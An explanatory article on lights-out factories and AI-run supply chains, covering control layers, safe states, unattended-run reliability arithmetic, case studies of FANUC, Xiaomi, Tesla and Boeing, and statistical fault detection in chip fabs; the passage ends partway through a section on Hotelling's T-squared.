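# Lights-out factories and self-orchestrating supply chains: the safety and reliability of production run by AI

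## What unattended production is and what it has to do without people

Lights-out production runs for a stated period with no people on the factory floor. It gets its name because machines can work in the dark, and many writers call such a plant a dark factory. For example, a machine shop might leave its milling machines cutting metal from six in the evening until six in the morning, when people come in to take away the finished parts and load fresh metal. Those twelve hours are the shop's unattended window, the time its owner intends it to run before a person next attends to it. Few plants stay dark around the clock. Siemens' *Lights-out factory*, an explainer from a company that sells software for the purpose, describes unattended cells as more common than unattended factories. It suggests a "lights-sparse" floor, dark only in certain areas, for manufacturers whose products come in many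 variants.

A self-orchestrating supply chain is one in which software places and adjusts orders, production and shipments without human approval of each decision. *Towards Autonomous Supply Chains* (Xu, Mak and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term "self-orchestrating", and its formal definition requires the key firms in the chain to make and enforce their own decisions "with little or no human intervention". The paper calls the ability to make decisions intelligence and the ability to carry them out automation. A firm can have one without the other. Its software might find a good replacement for a failed supplier but need a clerk to place the order, or it might place thousands of orders correctly by a fixed rule but be unable to respond when the supplier's plant burns down.

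Lights-out factories and self-orchestrating supply chains are connected in practice, because a factory with nobody in it needs the right material to arrive on time, and the orders that software places become work for machines. Much of the automation in both is conventional software that follows rules engineers wrote in advance. Here, AI means models that learned their behaviour from data, including AI agents, which are language models that take actions, such as placing orders, and respond to the results.

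### An empty floor, an absent supervisor and an AI in charge

People discussing dark factories often conflate three claims: that nobody is on the factory floor, that nobody is supervising, and that AI makes the decisions. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

In Siemens' account of the lights-out factory, people oversee it remotely and receive alerts when the plant needs them. *Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (2026) describes a design with a "mode switcher", which moves authority between AI agents, a hybrid mode and full remote operation, depending on the difficulty of the task, the system's confidence, safety limits and the quality of the communication link. A person in another city could therefore be steering a robot arm in the plant. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory argues in *Physical AI* (2026) that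 lights-out operation moves human work to exceptions, supervision and maintenance, and that the cost of this work becomes a main variable in whether the plant is profitable.

An unattended factory does not necessarily use AI. The international vocabulary standard for automation uses "automatic" for equipment that "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention" (quoted in Xia, 2026, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*). This definition does not require learning. Xia divides automation systems into automatons, which follow predefined logic in a closed and predictable setting, and autonomous systems, which interpret their situation and choose how to reach an objective. The milling machines that run all night are automatons. A learned model could also decide every job that people do in a crowded warehouse. *Agentic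 Business Process Management Systems* (2026) therefore distinguishes who executes each activity from who orchestrates the process. A human, a rule-based system or an AI agent can fill either role.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. In a supply chain, a purchasing agent with permission to spend up to some limit may consult a manager on most orders or on none. The written permission is the same in both cases, so a company's policy document is weak evidence of how often people check the agent's decisions.

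### The layers of control

Factory control is organized in layers, each slower and wider in scope than the one below it. *Incorporating Large Language Models into Production Systems for Enhanced Task Automation* (2024) describes the usual scheme, the automation pyramid, with levels for field devices, control, supervision, production planning and the enterprise. ISA-95, an industry standard for linking business systems to control systems, draws some of the boundaries differently. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* lists the time scale of each level in the standard.

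The lowest layer consists of sensors, which measure things like temperature, position and motor current, and actuators, the motors, valves and grippers that move things. AI is used here mainly with cameras. A trained vision model can classify a part as scratched or sound from a picture, which a simple light barrier cannot do.

The next layer is machine control, where the standard device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer. In most plants, it repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs (a scan cycle), responding in fractions of a second. The same inputs in the same state always produce the same outputs, which engineers value. AI is still mostly an add-on at this layer, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Sometimes a specialised module, such as one for visual inspection, feeds its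 result into the fixed logic. Otherwise, AI helps engineers draft control programs from a written specification or diagnose faults.

Liu and colleagues want AI at the centre instead, but even they don't let it control the actuators directly, because they consider real-time control by AI too risky. Their agent writes a control program, which ordinary deterministic logic then runs. In their demonstration, an agent built on the language model DeepSeek V4 received a text description of a sorting task, wrote the program and installed it on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer. It then revised the program for a harder version in which a camera and a vision model had to tell product types apart. Neither version needed manual help after the prompt. However, three coloured lamps stood in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. Because lamps can't jam or drop anything, the demonstration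 is evidence that an agent can write simple control logic, but very little evidence about how that logic would perform on a production line.

Plant supervision sits above the controllers. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems gather readings from across the plant, display them and let operators adjust the process. Fault detection means recognising from measurements that a machine, process or product has departed from normal, and much of it happens at this level. The conventional tool is an alarm limit on each reading. A learned model can compare many readings at once with the pattern of normal running, so it can catch a fault even when no single reading has crossed its limit. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) also lists diagnosing complex equipment and making maintenance decisions among the uses of AI agents.

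Production scheduling decides which job runs on which machine and when, over periods from minutes to days. Conventional planning software has long done this. *Industrial Agentic AI* assigns the joint scheduling of several lines to its more advanced agents, because the task spans machines and information systems that no isolated agent can handle. Xia's design is one way to connect a language model at this level without giving it unrestricted control of the plant. The model's output goes to a digital twin, a software representation that stays synchronised with the equipment and offers a defined set of services that the model can call.

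The top layer is ordering between firms, which happens over days to months and in which the software's output is a commitment to another company. Xu and colleagues grade supply chains from level 0, which is wholly manual, to level 6, in which the chain can handle even unforeseen situations. Software starts making its own decisions at level 4, where it might restock ahead of an expected surge in demand but still need a person to choose the supplier. The researchers' own prototype, a simulated meat wholesaler, shows how much simple rules can automate. After a user fills in an order form and clicks a button, software agents pick a supplier, arrange delivery and monitor the temperature of the goods. The agents follow predefined rules, such as comparing prices, rather than using language models, and Xu and colleagues call the result more automated than intelligent.

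It is harder to tell how much ordering AI does today. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Liability In Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a legal commentary, reports that Walmart uses AI agents to replenish stock and re-route shipments, and that agents at the freight company Flexport manage about 40% of its forwarding operations. But the World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous orchestration is the next frontier in supply chain management* (2025) described orchestration platforms as still in their infancy. In September 2026, Gieger and Metzger wrote in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* that most supply chains still depend on people to pass decisions between disconnected systems. Metzger works for SAP, which sells such software, so this admission carries some weight. Probably both accounts are right, and a few large firms are well ahead of the rest.

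Learned models therefore have the most freedom at the top of the stack and the least at the bottom. This is more reassuring for robot arms than for orders, where a mistake is slow to show and can spread to other firms. Gieger and Metzger warn that companies with similar data and optimisation logic could all rush to the same suppliers at once. Supply chains are already prone to the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from the shop back towards the factory.

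### What people on the floor do without a job description

Workers who mind machines do many things that no procedure lists. They hear a bearing start to whine or smell hot insulation before any alarm goes off. They take ten seconds to straighten a skewed carton that is blocking the conveyor, and don't record it. An experienced inspector judges that a casting is acceptable despite a mark that the drawings don't mention. Workers also sometimes stop the line on a hunch.

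Sensors can replace some of this. Microphones and vibration sensors pick up a failing bearing, often earlier than an ear would. But an engineer has to anticipate a fault, or at least the kind of signal it would give, before fitting a sensor for it, whereas a person walking past can notice things nobody anticipated. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) lists broader decisions that also stayed with people through earlier waves of factory digitalisation: rescheduling after a disturbance, trading cost against quality and delivery time, and judging what to do when the written procedure doesn't cover a situation. Gieger and Metzger similarly observe that what dispatchers, purchasers and shift managers know may never have been written down. They propose having people validate an agent's suggestions at first, so that the company builds up a record of such decisions, and then increasing the agent's autonomy.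 It is an open question whether that record would capture a worker's sense that something is wrong as well as routine choices.

The best-known attempt to build some of this watchfulness into machinery is Toyota's jidoka, which the company translates loosely as "automation with a human touch". In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, founder of the Toyota group, developed a power loom that stopped by itself when the weft thread broke, to avoid weaving faulty cloth. The principle has four steps: detect the abnormality, stop, fix the immediate problem, then find and remove the root cause. Toyota explains that nobody has to stand over a machine that stops itself, and that a lighted board, the andon, calls a worker only when something is wrong. Toyota's *Jidoka* guide also describes operators who can stop the flow whenever they notice anything suspicious. The stop cord they pull gives them a human override, meaning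 the ability to stop, change or take over what an automated system is doing.

Jidoka frees people from watching machines, but they still have to be close by, because the machine does only the first two steps and a person does the other two. When the floor is empty, either the machine stays stopped until morning or the plant automates the third step as well. The second option is self-correction, meaning automatic action that returns a process to its target or recovers from a stop. A simple example is a gripper that drops a part and tries again. The override also changes, because a person who stops the line from a control room sees only what the cameras show and depends on the network to carry the command.

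Toyota holds that machines cannot take over the fourth step at all. It says that machines, robots and IT cannot evolve any further on their own, and that only people can make the continual small improvements it calls kaizen. This is company doctrine, and Liu and colleagues propose the opposite, an industrial agent that refines its skills from operating data and develops new ones. They did not test that part of the proposal with their three lamps. Toyota's more durable argument may be the practical one that engineers should first do a job well by hand and learn what goes wrong, because otherwise they will not know which abnormalities the machine has to detect.

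### When stopping is safe and when it is not

Jidoka relies on stopping, which raises the difference between safety and reliability. Reliability is about whether the plant keeps doing its job, and safety is about whether it harms anyone or anything. The two are easy to confuse in an unattended plant.

Suppose a drill breaks in an unattended machining cell at two in the morning. The controller detects the change in motor load and stops the spindle. The owner loses six hours of production, but nobody is at risk, so this is a failure of reliability and not of safety. In a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat, however, a complete stop is dangerous. If a fault shuts down everything, including the stirrer and the cooling-water pump, the reaction continues and its contents get hotter. The heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, and the vessel may burst.

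Engineers therefore speak of a safe state, a condition of the plant in which a given hazard cannot cause harm. For the drill, it is a standstill. For the reactor, it might be closed feed valves with the stirrer and cooling still running, which requires electricity and working pumps. A safety function brings the plant to its safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. For instance, it might shut the feed when the temperature passes a limit. An interlock is a fixed rule in hardware or software that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold, such as one that keeps the feed valve from opening unless cooling water is flowing. The safety integrity level (SIL) grades how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. It runs from 1 to 4, and each level allows roughly a tenth of the dangerous failures allowed by the level below.

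None of these safeguards depends on AI, which is part of why they are useful in a plant that uses it. An interlock blocks a bad command whether a tired operator or a language model issued it. Ordering between firms has no natural equivalent, so someone has to decide to write one, such as a cap on the value of an order that can go out without a signature.

Safety and reliability can also conflict. A detector that halts the line at the slightest sign of a fault will catch more real faults but also raise more false alarms. A worker nearby can restart the line within a minute of a false alarm, but on an empty floor it can stay stopped for the rest of the night. The owner of a dark factory therefore has a stronger motive than most to make the detectors less sensitive.

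### How long a line can run alone

A simple calculation shows why long unattended windows are hard to achieve. It assumes a line of forty stations in series with no stock between them, so that when one stops they all do. It also assumes that stoppages begin independently at each station and at a constant rate.

The line runs only when all forty stations do. If each station is available 99.5% of the time, the line is available about 82% of the time (0.995⁴⁰) and stopped for almost a fifth of it.

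How long the line can run without a person, though, depends on how often a station needs one, which availability does not measure. A station that jams for 18 seconds every hour is available 99.5% of the time, and so is one that breaks down every 2,000 hours and takes ten hours to repair. If a person has to fix both, the first will interrupt an unattended run within about an hour, while the second may run for months.

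If each station on a 40-station line needs a person once every 2,000 hours on average, the line as a whole needs one every 50 hours. If these calls occur at a constant rate, the chance of getting through *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/50), or 85% for an 8-hour night shift. The Japanese robot maker FANUC is known for unattended runs of a month. Over 30 days, or 720 hours, this line would average about 14 calls, and the chance of none would be less than one in a million.

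If the line clears 95% of these stops by itself, a call comes every 1,000 hours on average, and the chance of a month without a call rises to about 49%.

| Unattended window | No automatic clearing | 95% of stops cleared | 99% of stops cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 85% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 60 hours (a weekend) | 30% | 94% | 99% |
| 720 hours (30 days) | under 0.0001% | 49% | 87% |

Real lines break both assumptions. Tools wear and bins fill up, so calls become more likely as the window goes on. Since people usually fit fresh tools and empty the bins before they leave, a short window should go better than the formula predicts and a long one worse. Stops are also not independent, because a dip in the power supply or a bad batch of material can halt a dozen stations together. If the recovery routine cannot handle that material at one station, it will probably fail at the others. Engineers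 call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components meant to back each other up. The figure of once in 2,000 hours is also suspect if it comes from the plant's own records, because they omit quick fixes, such as someone straightening a carton in ten seconds.

The arithmetic also gives an idea of what assurance (the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe or reliable for a stated use) would take. For a 90% chance of a month in which the line clears every stop, it needs to clear about 99.3% of its stops. To show that with 95% confidence from operating experience alone, it would have to clear about 408 stops in a row. At 14 stops a month, that would take more than two years, and any change of product or software in that time would make some of the earlier evidence doubtful.

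## Factories that run unattended and factories that returned to people

FANUC, whose robots are said to build other robots with nobody there, is the usual example of lights-out production. Bao Lam (2025), in *No lights, no workers*, traces this story to a CNN Money report that by 2003 a FANUC plant near Mount Fuji ran unsupervised for up to a month and built about 50 robots a day. FANUC's current *Introduction of Factories* mentions unmanned running only for the factories that machine metal parts, "for long hours, including nights and weekends". In assembly, robots put together tool changers by themselves, but people assemble spindles and heavy units with collaborative robots, which are designed to work alongside them. BLDGBLOG (2010) quoted a press report of perhaps four people on a floor the size of a football field.

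FANUC's plants still have a few workers, and machining runs unattended for the longest periods. The Tsukuba site, which opened in 2018, has thirteen robot cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes cameras, programmed retries and automatic carts, but doesn't mention a learned model making decisions. The company also monitors the temperature there, partly to protect workers from heatstroke.

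### What visitors found at other well-known plants

Philips makes electric shavers at Drachten in the Netherlands. *Full Automation* (2023), an editorial in the trade magazine Machine Design, reports that the plant runs with 128 robots and nine quality-assurance workers. Markoff (2012), a reporter, saw the same number of robots eleven years earlier and described them in *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* as camera-guided arms that worked three shifts a day, every day of the year. One arm put three bends in each pair of connector wires and slipped the wires into tiny holes. Glass cages protected the people supervising the arms.

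The nine workers can't be the whole workforce at Drachten. Philips says more than 1,500 people work there, although that includes product developers and staff who make other goods. In May 2026 the company was still advertising for an assembly engineer at the site. The nine may well have been the inspectors on particular lines, and people have since repeated the number as if it described the whole factory.

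The gap between claim and observation is wider at Xiaomi's phone plant in Changping, Beijing. New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* reported that no humans worked on the production lines, though Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, had claimed full automation only for the "key processes". *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* (Zhakiyanova, 2026) reported about 220 workers on a 310-metre line, who inspected products and stepped in when something went wrong. *Factory visit at Xiaomi* (Schmidt) described people cleaning camera lenses under a microscope. According to *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026), workers also move finished phones to the packaging equipment and load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards.

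These visits are better evidence than the slogans, but they weren't audits. Xiaomi invited Schmidt and banned photography inside the factory, and many of the numbers are the company's own. Making a phone every six seconds around the clock would produce about 5.3 million a year, but Xiaomi gives the plant's capacity as more than 10 million. The six-second pace may describe one of several lines, and if so, the staff figure of 220 may also cover only one line. Xiaomi's automation rate of 81% is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts production steps, working hours or something else.

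The labour saving still looks large, even though the factory does not run unattended. Schmidt compares the line with a conventional one that needed about 450 people to make 300 phones an hour. Xiaomi's line makes 600 an hour with 220 people, so output per worker is about four times as high.

Xiaomi says that AI adjusts the process as it runs, for example by recalculating the pump pressure when the weather changes the thickness of an adhesive. That would be full self-correction, but no outside test of it has appeared. For larger deviations, Schmidt describes an alarm that brings technicians at once, so recovering from these depends on people being nearby.

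*探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Visiting 'dark factories'"; 武 and 洪, 2026) describes visits by reporters from Xinhua, China's state news agency, to two plants in the country's north-east in September 2026. At ten at night in a machine-tool workshop in Shenyang, the reporters saw driverless carts delivering workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, with almost nobody in sight. A manager told them that one person used to mind one or two machines at most, and that efficiency had risen by 50%. The AI they describe in the workshop monitors the building for open flames and for people smoking, and smoking detection is useful only where people still come in. It does not control the cutting.

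The other plant processes ore for the steelmaker Ansteel. Two large ball mills, rotating drums that grind rock, run with no workers on the floor, while robots patrol and clean. Staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. 武 and 洪 credit AI, big data and cloud computing for this, but do not say which decisions the AI makes.

### One machining cell through a night

Unattended running is most mature in machining, and following one cell through a night shows why. The cell is a composite. Its loading and retries follow FANUC's account of Tsukuba, its tool monitoring follows common practice on computer-controlled machine tools, and the numbers are illustrative.

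At six in the evening the operator fills a bin with rough castings, empties the container of metal chips, tops up the coolant and goes home. Each part takes ten minutes, so the cell should finish 72 by six the next morning.

A camera finds a casting in the jumbled bin, and a robot lifts it with an electromagnet or a suction gripper. A second camera check gives its exact position, and a motorised hand adjusts to its width and sets it in the fixture, the clamp that holds it for cutting. When the camera fails to find the part, the cell tries again instead of stopping. FANUC regards preventing such minor stoppages as the key to running the factory. Many fixtures also blow air through small holes in the surfaces the part should rest on. If a stray chip is holding the part up, the air escapes and an interlock keeps the spindle from starting.

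Next the machine picks up a touch probe, a stylus that signals on contact, and taps the casting at several points to locate it. The controller shifts its coordinates to match the casting's position. After cutting, the probe checks the size of a bore. If the bore is a hundredth of a millimetre too small because the cutting edge has worn, the controller moves the tool out to compensate on the next part.

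This check can pass a bad part because the probe and the cutting tool are mounted on the same machine. If heat distorts the machine's frame, the cut and the measurement are wrong in the same way, a small example of a common-cause failure. FANUC's line also feeds parts automatically to a separate coordinate measuring machine, which does not share that error.

Tools wear out during the night, and the controller can detect this from the spindle load. A blunt drill needs more torque, so the motor draws more current. Suppose a sharp drill uses 40% of the motor's rated load. The engineer might set the controller to replace the drill at 52% and to stop immediately at 80%. A load close to zero is also a warning, because the drill has probably snapped and the stump is turning in air.

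When the load crosses the replacement limit, the controller marks the drill as worn and takes an identical spare from the tool magazine, a rack built into the machine. If each drill lasts 30 parts, the night needs three drills and a 60-hour weekend needs twelve. A part that uses twenty different tools, each wearing at the same rate, would need 240 places in the magazine for the weekend. A second product with its own tools would need still more, so product variety limits how long the machine can run unattended.

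The load signal can also give a false alarm, because a batch of harder castings raises the load just as a blunt drill does. The controller would then throw out good drills one after another and run out of spares long before morning.

Suppose a drill breaks inside a hole at ten past two in the morning. The controller stops the feed and retracts the spindle. The robot puts the part on a shelf for suspect parts, because a piece of the drill may still be in it. The cell then fits a spare drill and machines another casting. If that part measures correctly, production continues. If it is also bad, the cause is probably the process rather than the casting, so the cell stops and messages whoever is on call. That person can check a camera and restart the cell remotely, drive in, or go back to sleep and lose four hours of production. Entering the cell is dangerous, and maintenance workers at other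 plants have been killed doing so.

Conventional programming can do all of this except find the parts in some cells, where a learned vision model may help. FANUC lists visual inspection and screw inspection as tasks that it still finds difficult to automate. If a fault affects the parts in a way that no sensor measures, the cell may make 72 bad parts overnight and record no errors. In a survey reported by Supply Chain Management Review, manufacturers named the risk of undetected quality problems as the biggest hurdle to lights-out production after cost.

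### How common unattended running is

Many articles claim that 60% of manufacturers would adopt lights-out production by 2026 and credit the research firm Gartner. Dassault Systèmes' *Gartner ® Report* shows that Gartner predicted in February 2021 that 60% of manufacturers would have more than two completely lights-out processes by 2025. A fuller version in Process Technology (2022) adds "in at least one of their facilities". A company with fifty buildings could therefore meet the criterion with three unattended processes in one of them. *Autonomous Factories*, from the software vendor iFactory, changes the date to 2026 and the criterion to "some form of lights-out manufacturing".

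Gartner (2025) surveyed 128 leaders responsible for manufacturing or supply chains and found that two-thirds of their organisations were not pursuing the redesign that advanced automation needs.

The best measurements of unattended production come from American machine shops. The trade publisher Gardner surveys them every year and compares the top-scoring fifth with the rest. In 2025, 71% of the top shops and 54% of the others ran machines unattended, according to *Advancing Means Getting Ahead* (2026), an article from AMT, the American machine-tool industry's association. Weighting the groups by size gives about 57% overall. AMT's *Job Shops by the Numbers* (2022) put the share at 58%. Participation is voluntary, so the two figures may not cover comparable shops, but if they do, the practice has hardly spread in three years.

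This seems to conflict with the impression of Zelinski, a trade journalist, in *How to Succeed at Lights-Out Machining* that lights-out machining is becoming much more common. Both could be right if shops that already ran unattended now do so for longer, because the survey's yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish between an hour after closing time and a whole weekend.

Shops can run unattended without loading robots. Only 54% of the top shops and 27% of the others used robots to load and unload parts, so at least 17% of the top shops and at least 27% of the others ran unattended without them. These shops could use older devices, such as a feeder that pushes a long metal bar into a lathe or a changer that swaps pallets of clamped parts.

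Counts of robots and smart factories are even weaker evidence of unattended production, because a factory can qualify as smart or have thousands of robots and still have hundreds of people on every shift. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, and a world average of 152 per 10,000 manufacturing employees. 武 and 洪 report that China has more than 56,000 "basic-level" smart factories, about 500 "excellent" ones and 15 in the leading class.

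In its 2026 predictions, reported in Bassetti Group's *Gartner Manufacturing Predicts*, Gartner estimates that semi-autonomous agents manage 2% of key uses in production, quality and maintenance. It expects this share to reach 10% by 2030, with humans keeping final approval.

### General Motors, Tesla and Boeing

Some manufacturers automated heavily and then gave work back to people. General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on plants and equipment in the 1980s. About 260 robots welded bodies, sprayed paint and fitted parts at its showpiece, the Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant, which opened in 1985, and driverless carts carried components. Press accounts of the time describe robots that painted each other, hit cars or fitted the wrong parts, and carts that stood still while technicians searched for software faults.

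The plant built Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles together, so the equipment had to identify each car and its exact position. When either was wrong, a robot went through its programmed motions anyway. People repaired the faulty work and took back some of the robots' jobs, and GM cut its robot orders. GM's main robot supplier was GMF Robotics, its joint venture with FANUC, so the quality of FANUC's robots can't explain why FANUC's machines could run through the night while GM's could not get through a shift.

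GM also ran a plant with Toyota in Fremont, California, which had far less automation than Hamtramck but saved more labour by organising ordinary work better. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that assembling a car at Fremont took about 19 hours of labour, compared with 31 at GM's older plant in Framingham.

Tesla later bought the Fremont factory and tried to automate its Model 3 line there. Elon Musk called the goal the "alien dreadnought", a factory so automated that it would look like something from another civilisation. Tesla aimed to build 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but it built only 2,425 Model 3s in that year's last quarter. In April 2018 Musk said the company had removed a complex network of conveyor belts because it did not work, and wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake".

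One of the failed machines was meant to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs. Musk told investors that machines are bad at picking up pieces of fluff and human hands are much better. A soft mat bends differently each time, so its edge may not be where the gripper closes. Tesla then tested cars with and without the mat, heard no difference and dropped the part. In June it put up a large tent beside the factory. People did much of the final assembly by hand in the tent, and at the end of that month Tesla reached 5,000 cars in a week.

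Tesla built a robot to lay mats that the car did not need, which supports Toyota's rule of doing a job well by hand before automating it. If workers had laid the mats by hand first, engineers would have had an easy chance to ask what the mats were for.

Boeing tried to automate a narrower job, joining the fuselage panels of its 777 airliner, which takes tens of thousands of fasteners per aircraft. It developed a system with the robot maker KUKA in which pairs of robots, one outside the fuselage and one inside, drilled the holes and installed the fasteners. Each pair had to work at the same spot on opposite sides of a large, slightly flexible skin. The pairs had trouble staying synchronized, and mechanics had to finish or repair the robots' work.

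In 2019 Boeing confirmed that it was abandoning the system. Its replacement, the flex track, is a drilling machine that moves along a rail attached to the fuselage, and mechanics install the fasteners by hand. Boeing kept automation for drilling, which requires the machine to position itself on only one surface, and gave people the fastening, which requires coordinated work on both sides of the fuselage skin.

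These plants used programmed robots with, at most, early or limited machine vision, so their failures provide little direct evidence about AI. The failures do show what a learned system would have to cope with.

### Does low variety explain it?

A common explanation is that a plant can run unattended if it makes few products in large numbers. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds that the convincing results come from such work, such as a cell that makes one part for weeks. Siemens likewise says a lights-out factory is easy to implement for a standard product on a fixed schedule. The consultancy Roland Berger reports in *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* (2026) that the engine maker MTU has a fully automated process for airfoils, the blade-shaped parts of a jet engine, that can run unattended for up to 66 hours.

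GM's mix of cars fits this explanation, and Singh adds that changing the product mix can expose how fragile a repetitive automated line is.

Low product variety does not by itself explain which factories can run unattended. In early 2018 Tesla was trying to build one model, with few options, in enormous numbers, which is as close to low variety as a car factory gets. Boeing's robots also worked on a single family of aircraft, yet both companies returned work to people. Machine shops take many different jobs, and the best of them had a median batch of just 95 parts in AMT's 2022 figures, but most of them run something unattended.

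Whether variation is known in advance matters more than how much of it there is. A machine shop can run ten different parts in one night if someone has written and tested ten programs, loaded the tools and entered which part is on which pallet. But a casting may be harder than the last one, a mat may have folded over, or a panel may have sagged by a millimetre without anyone knowing beforehand. The machine then has to measure the difference and have a response ready, or it will keep running as before.

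Roland Berger names flexible parts such as cables and tubes among the main obstacles to automating assembly. At Philips' factory in Drachten, the robot bends the wire immediately before inserting it, so the wire has a known shape when it reaches the hole. The engineers removed most of the uncertainty about this particular wire, but did not give the robot a general ability to handle wire.

Xiaomi handles variety in another way, by making only one phone model in each run. Schmidt reports that the plant can convert a line to a new model in ten hours, down from a week. Even so, a plant that changed models every day would spend much of its time setting up between runs.

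Gardner's profit figures also suggest that unattended machining is more profitable when the process is well controlled. In the survey data that Zelinski discusses with the analyst Steve Kline, shops with no formal method for improving their processes had a median profit margin of about 1%, whether or not they machined unattended. Among shops with such a method, the median was 5% without unattended machining and 8% with it. This is a correlation, and well-run shops may simply be better at everything. Still, it is what one would expect if running a poorly controlled process overnight mostly produces scrap and stopped machines.

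If this version of the explanation is right, better sensing should let a machine run unattended for longer even if the product range stays as wide, because the machine will recognise more of the differences it encounters. This is the main reason to expect AI to help.

### Cameras and general-purpose robots in 2026

Learned vision models are already useful for finding parts and judging surfaces. AMT's 2026 article reports that the carmaker Stellantis is introducing AI in its factories for vision systems, machine diagnostics and part picking, among other tasks. Each of these uses removes some reasons to call a person. Visual inspection, which FANUC has not solved, is an obvious candidate for AI too.

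A detected problem still needs a response. Singh notes that many industrial digital twins are really "digital shadows", dashboards that receive data from the equipment but cannot send commands back. Such a system may predict at midnight that a bearing will fail by 3 a.m., but the prediction helps only if someone is awake to read it.

The clearest evidence on general-purpose handling comes from Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan, which has a sense of touch and, according to the same AMT article, can handle about 75% of the items in the company's fulfilment centres. It can also recognise an item it can't handle and alert a human. This is impressive given how varied the items are, but it requires people in the building, because on an unattended floor the remaining quarter would accumulate until staff returned.

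Car assembly will be harder to run unattended. *Elveszik az autógyártók munkáját* (2026), an article on the Hungarian motoring site Vezess, reports that carmakers have automated every step except fitting wiring harnesses and interior parts. It cites a forecast by Gartner and Warburg Research that the first dark car plant will be running by 2030 at the latest. However, the remaining steps involve soft, tangled parts in tight spaces, much like the mats that Tesla's robot failed to handle, and the article says carmakers would have to fundamentally redesign their vehicles to automate them.

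Humanoid robots are the other hope, since they could in principle take over a worker's station without a redesign. The first practical trials in car plants were only starting in 2026, and the mass market was still far off, according to the Czech news report *Humanoidní roboti míří do automobilek* from iDNES.cz. The International Federation of Robotics says humanoids still have to prove their reliability and efficiency, according to ProcessOnline's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026*.

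Robots must be extremely reliable to run unattended. At Xiaomi's pace of 600 phones an hour, a station handles 4,800 phones in an eight-hour night. A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time would fail about once every 100 minutes, and to average only one failure a night it would need a success rate of about 99.98%. Establishing such a rate takes more than a demonstration video. A log of several weeks' production could do it if it recorded every time a person stepped in, but the public accounts of FANUC, Philips and Xiaomi don't include a count of these interventions.

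## Chip plants: detecting faults and correcting them from run to run

Semiconductor plants, or fabs, measure their machines more closely than most factories do and act on many of the measurements automatically. A fab builds chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, in hundreds of steps that coat the wafer, print patterns on it with light and etch material away. Robots carry the wafers between steps. TSMC's *Intelligent Operations*, a page from the world's largest contract chipmaker, describes automated handling systems and mobile robots that connect several of its fabs. People still maintain the machines, which the industry calls tools, and investigate unfamiliar faults, but chipmakers would like to rely on fewer people. *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* (Uko, 2026) describes the three companies' work on a common charging standard as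 part of a push towards unmanned fabs.

Much of the fault detection and self-correction in a chip plant uses statistical methods that predate modern AI. Learned models now supplement these methods, mainly by spotting unusual sensor patterns, inspecting wafer images and predicting measurements that would take too long to make.

### Limits on one sensor and on a thousand

The basic tool of fault detection is the control limit. Suppose the pressure in an etching chamber averages 50 units in normal operation, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Engineers commonly set the limits three standard deviations on either side of the average, here at 48.5 and 51.5. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 99.73% of them fall inside these limits. A healthy chamber therefore gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, which is tolerable for one sensor.

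A 0.27% chance of a false alarm at each reading is too high for a plant with 1,000 sensors. If the sensors are independent, the plant averages 2.7 false alarms per round of readings, and only about 7% of rounds have none (0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰). With one round a minute, that makes almost 3,900 false alarms a day. Nobody could check them all, and if every alarm stopped a tool, the fab would hardly run.

Wider limits, at 4.9 standard deviations, would reduce false alarms to about one in every 1,000 readings of all thousand sensors, but they would also slow detection. If a fault shifts one sensor by three standard deviations, the original limits catch it in half of all readings, so detection takes two readings on average. The wider limits catch it in about 3% of readings, so detection takes 34 on average. A missed fault can do far more damage than a false alarm, as happened when smoke detection failed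 at the online grocer Ocado's Andover warehouse in 2019.

### Many sensors, one measure

Separate limits for each sensor also don't account for how the readings relate. In many chambers, pressure rises when gas flow rises. If both are somewhat high, the tool is probably fine, but high flow with low pressure may mean that gas is escaping somewhere, even though each reading is within its own limits.

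Hotelling's T-squared, named after the statistician Harold Hotelling, combines the readings into one number that takes these relations into account:

T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of current readings, m is the list of their normal averages, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each sensor varies and how each pair varies together. For two sensors, with readings z₁ and z₂ measured in standard deviations from normal and a correlation of r, the formula becomes

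T² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose flow and pressure have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above their means, T² is 4.2. If flow is two standard deviations above its mean and pressure is two below, T² is 80. A limit of 11.8 gives one false alarm in 370 readings, so only the second case raises an alarm.

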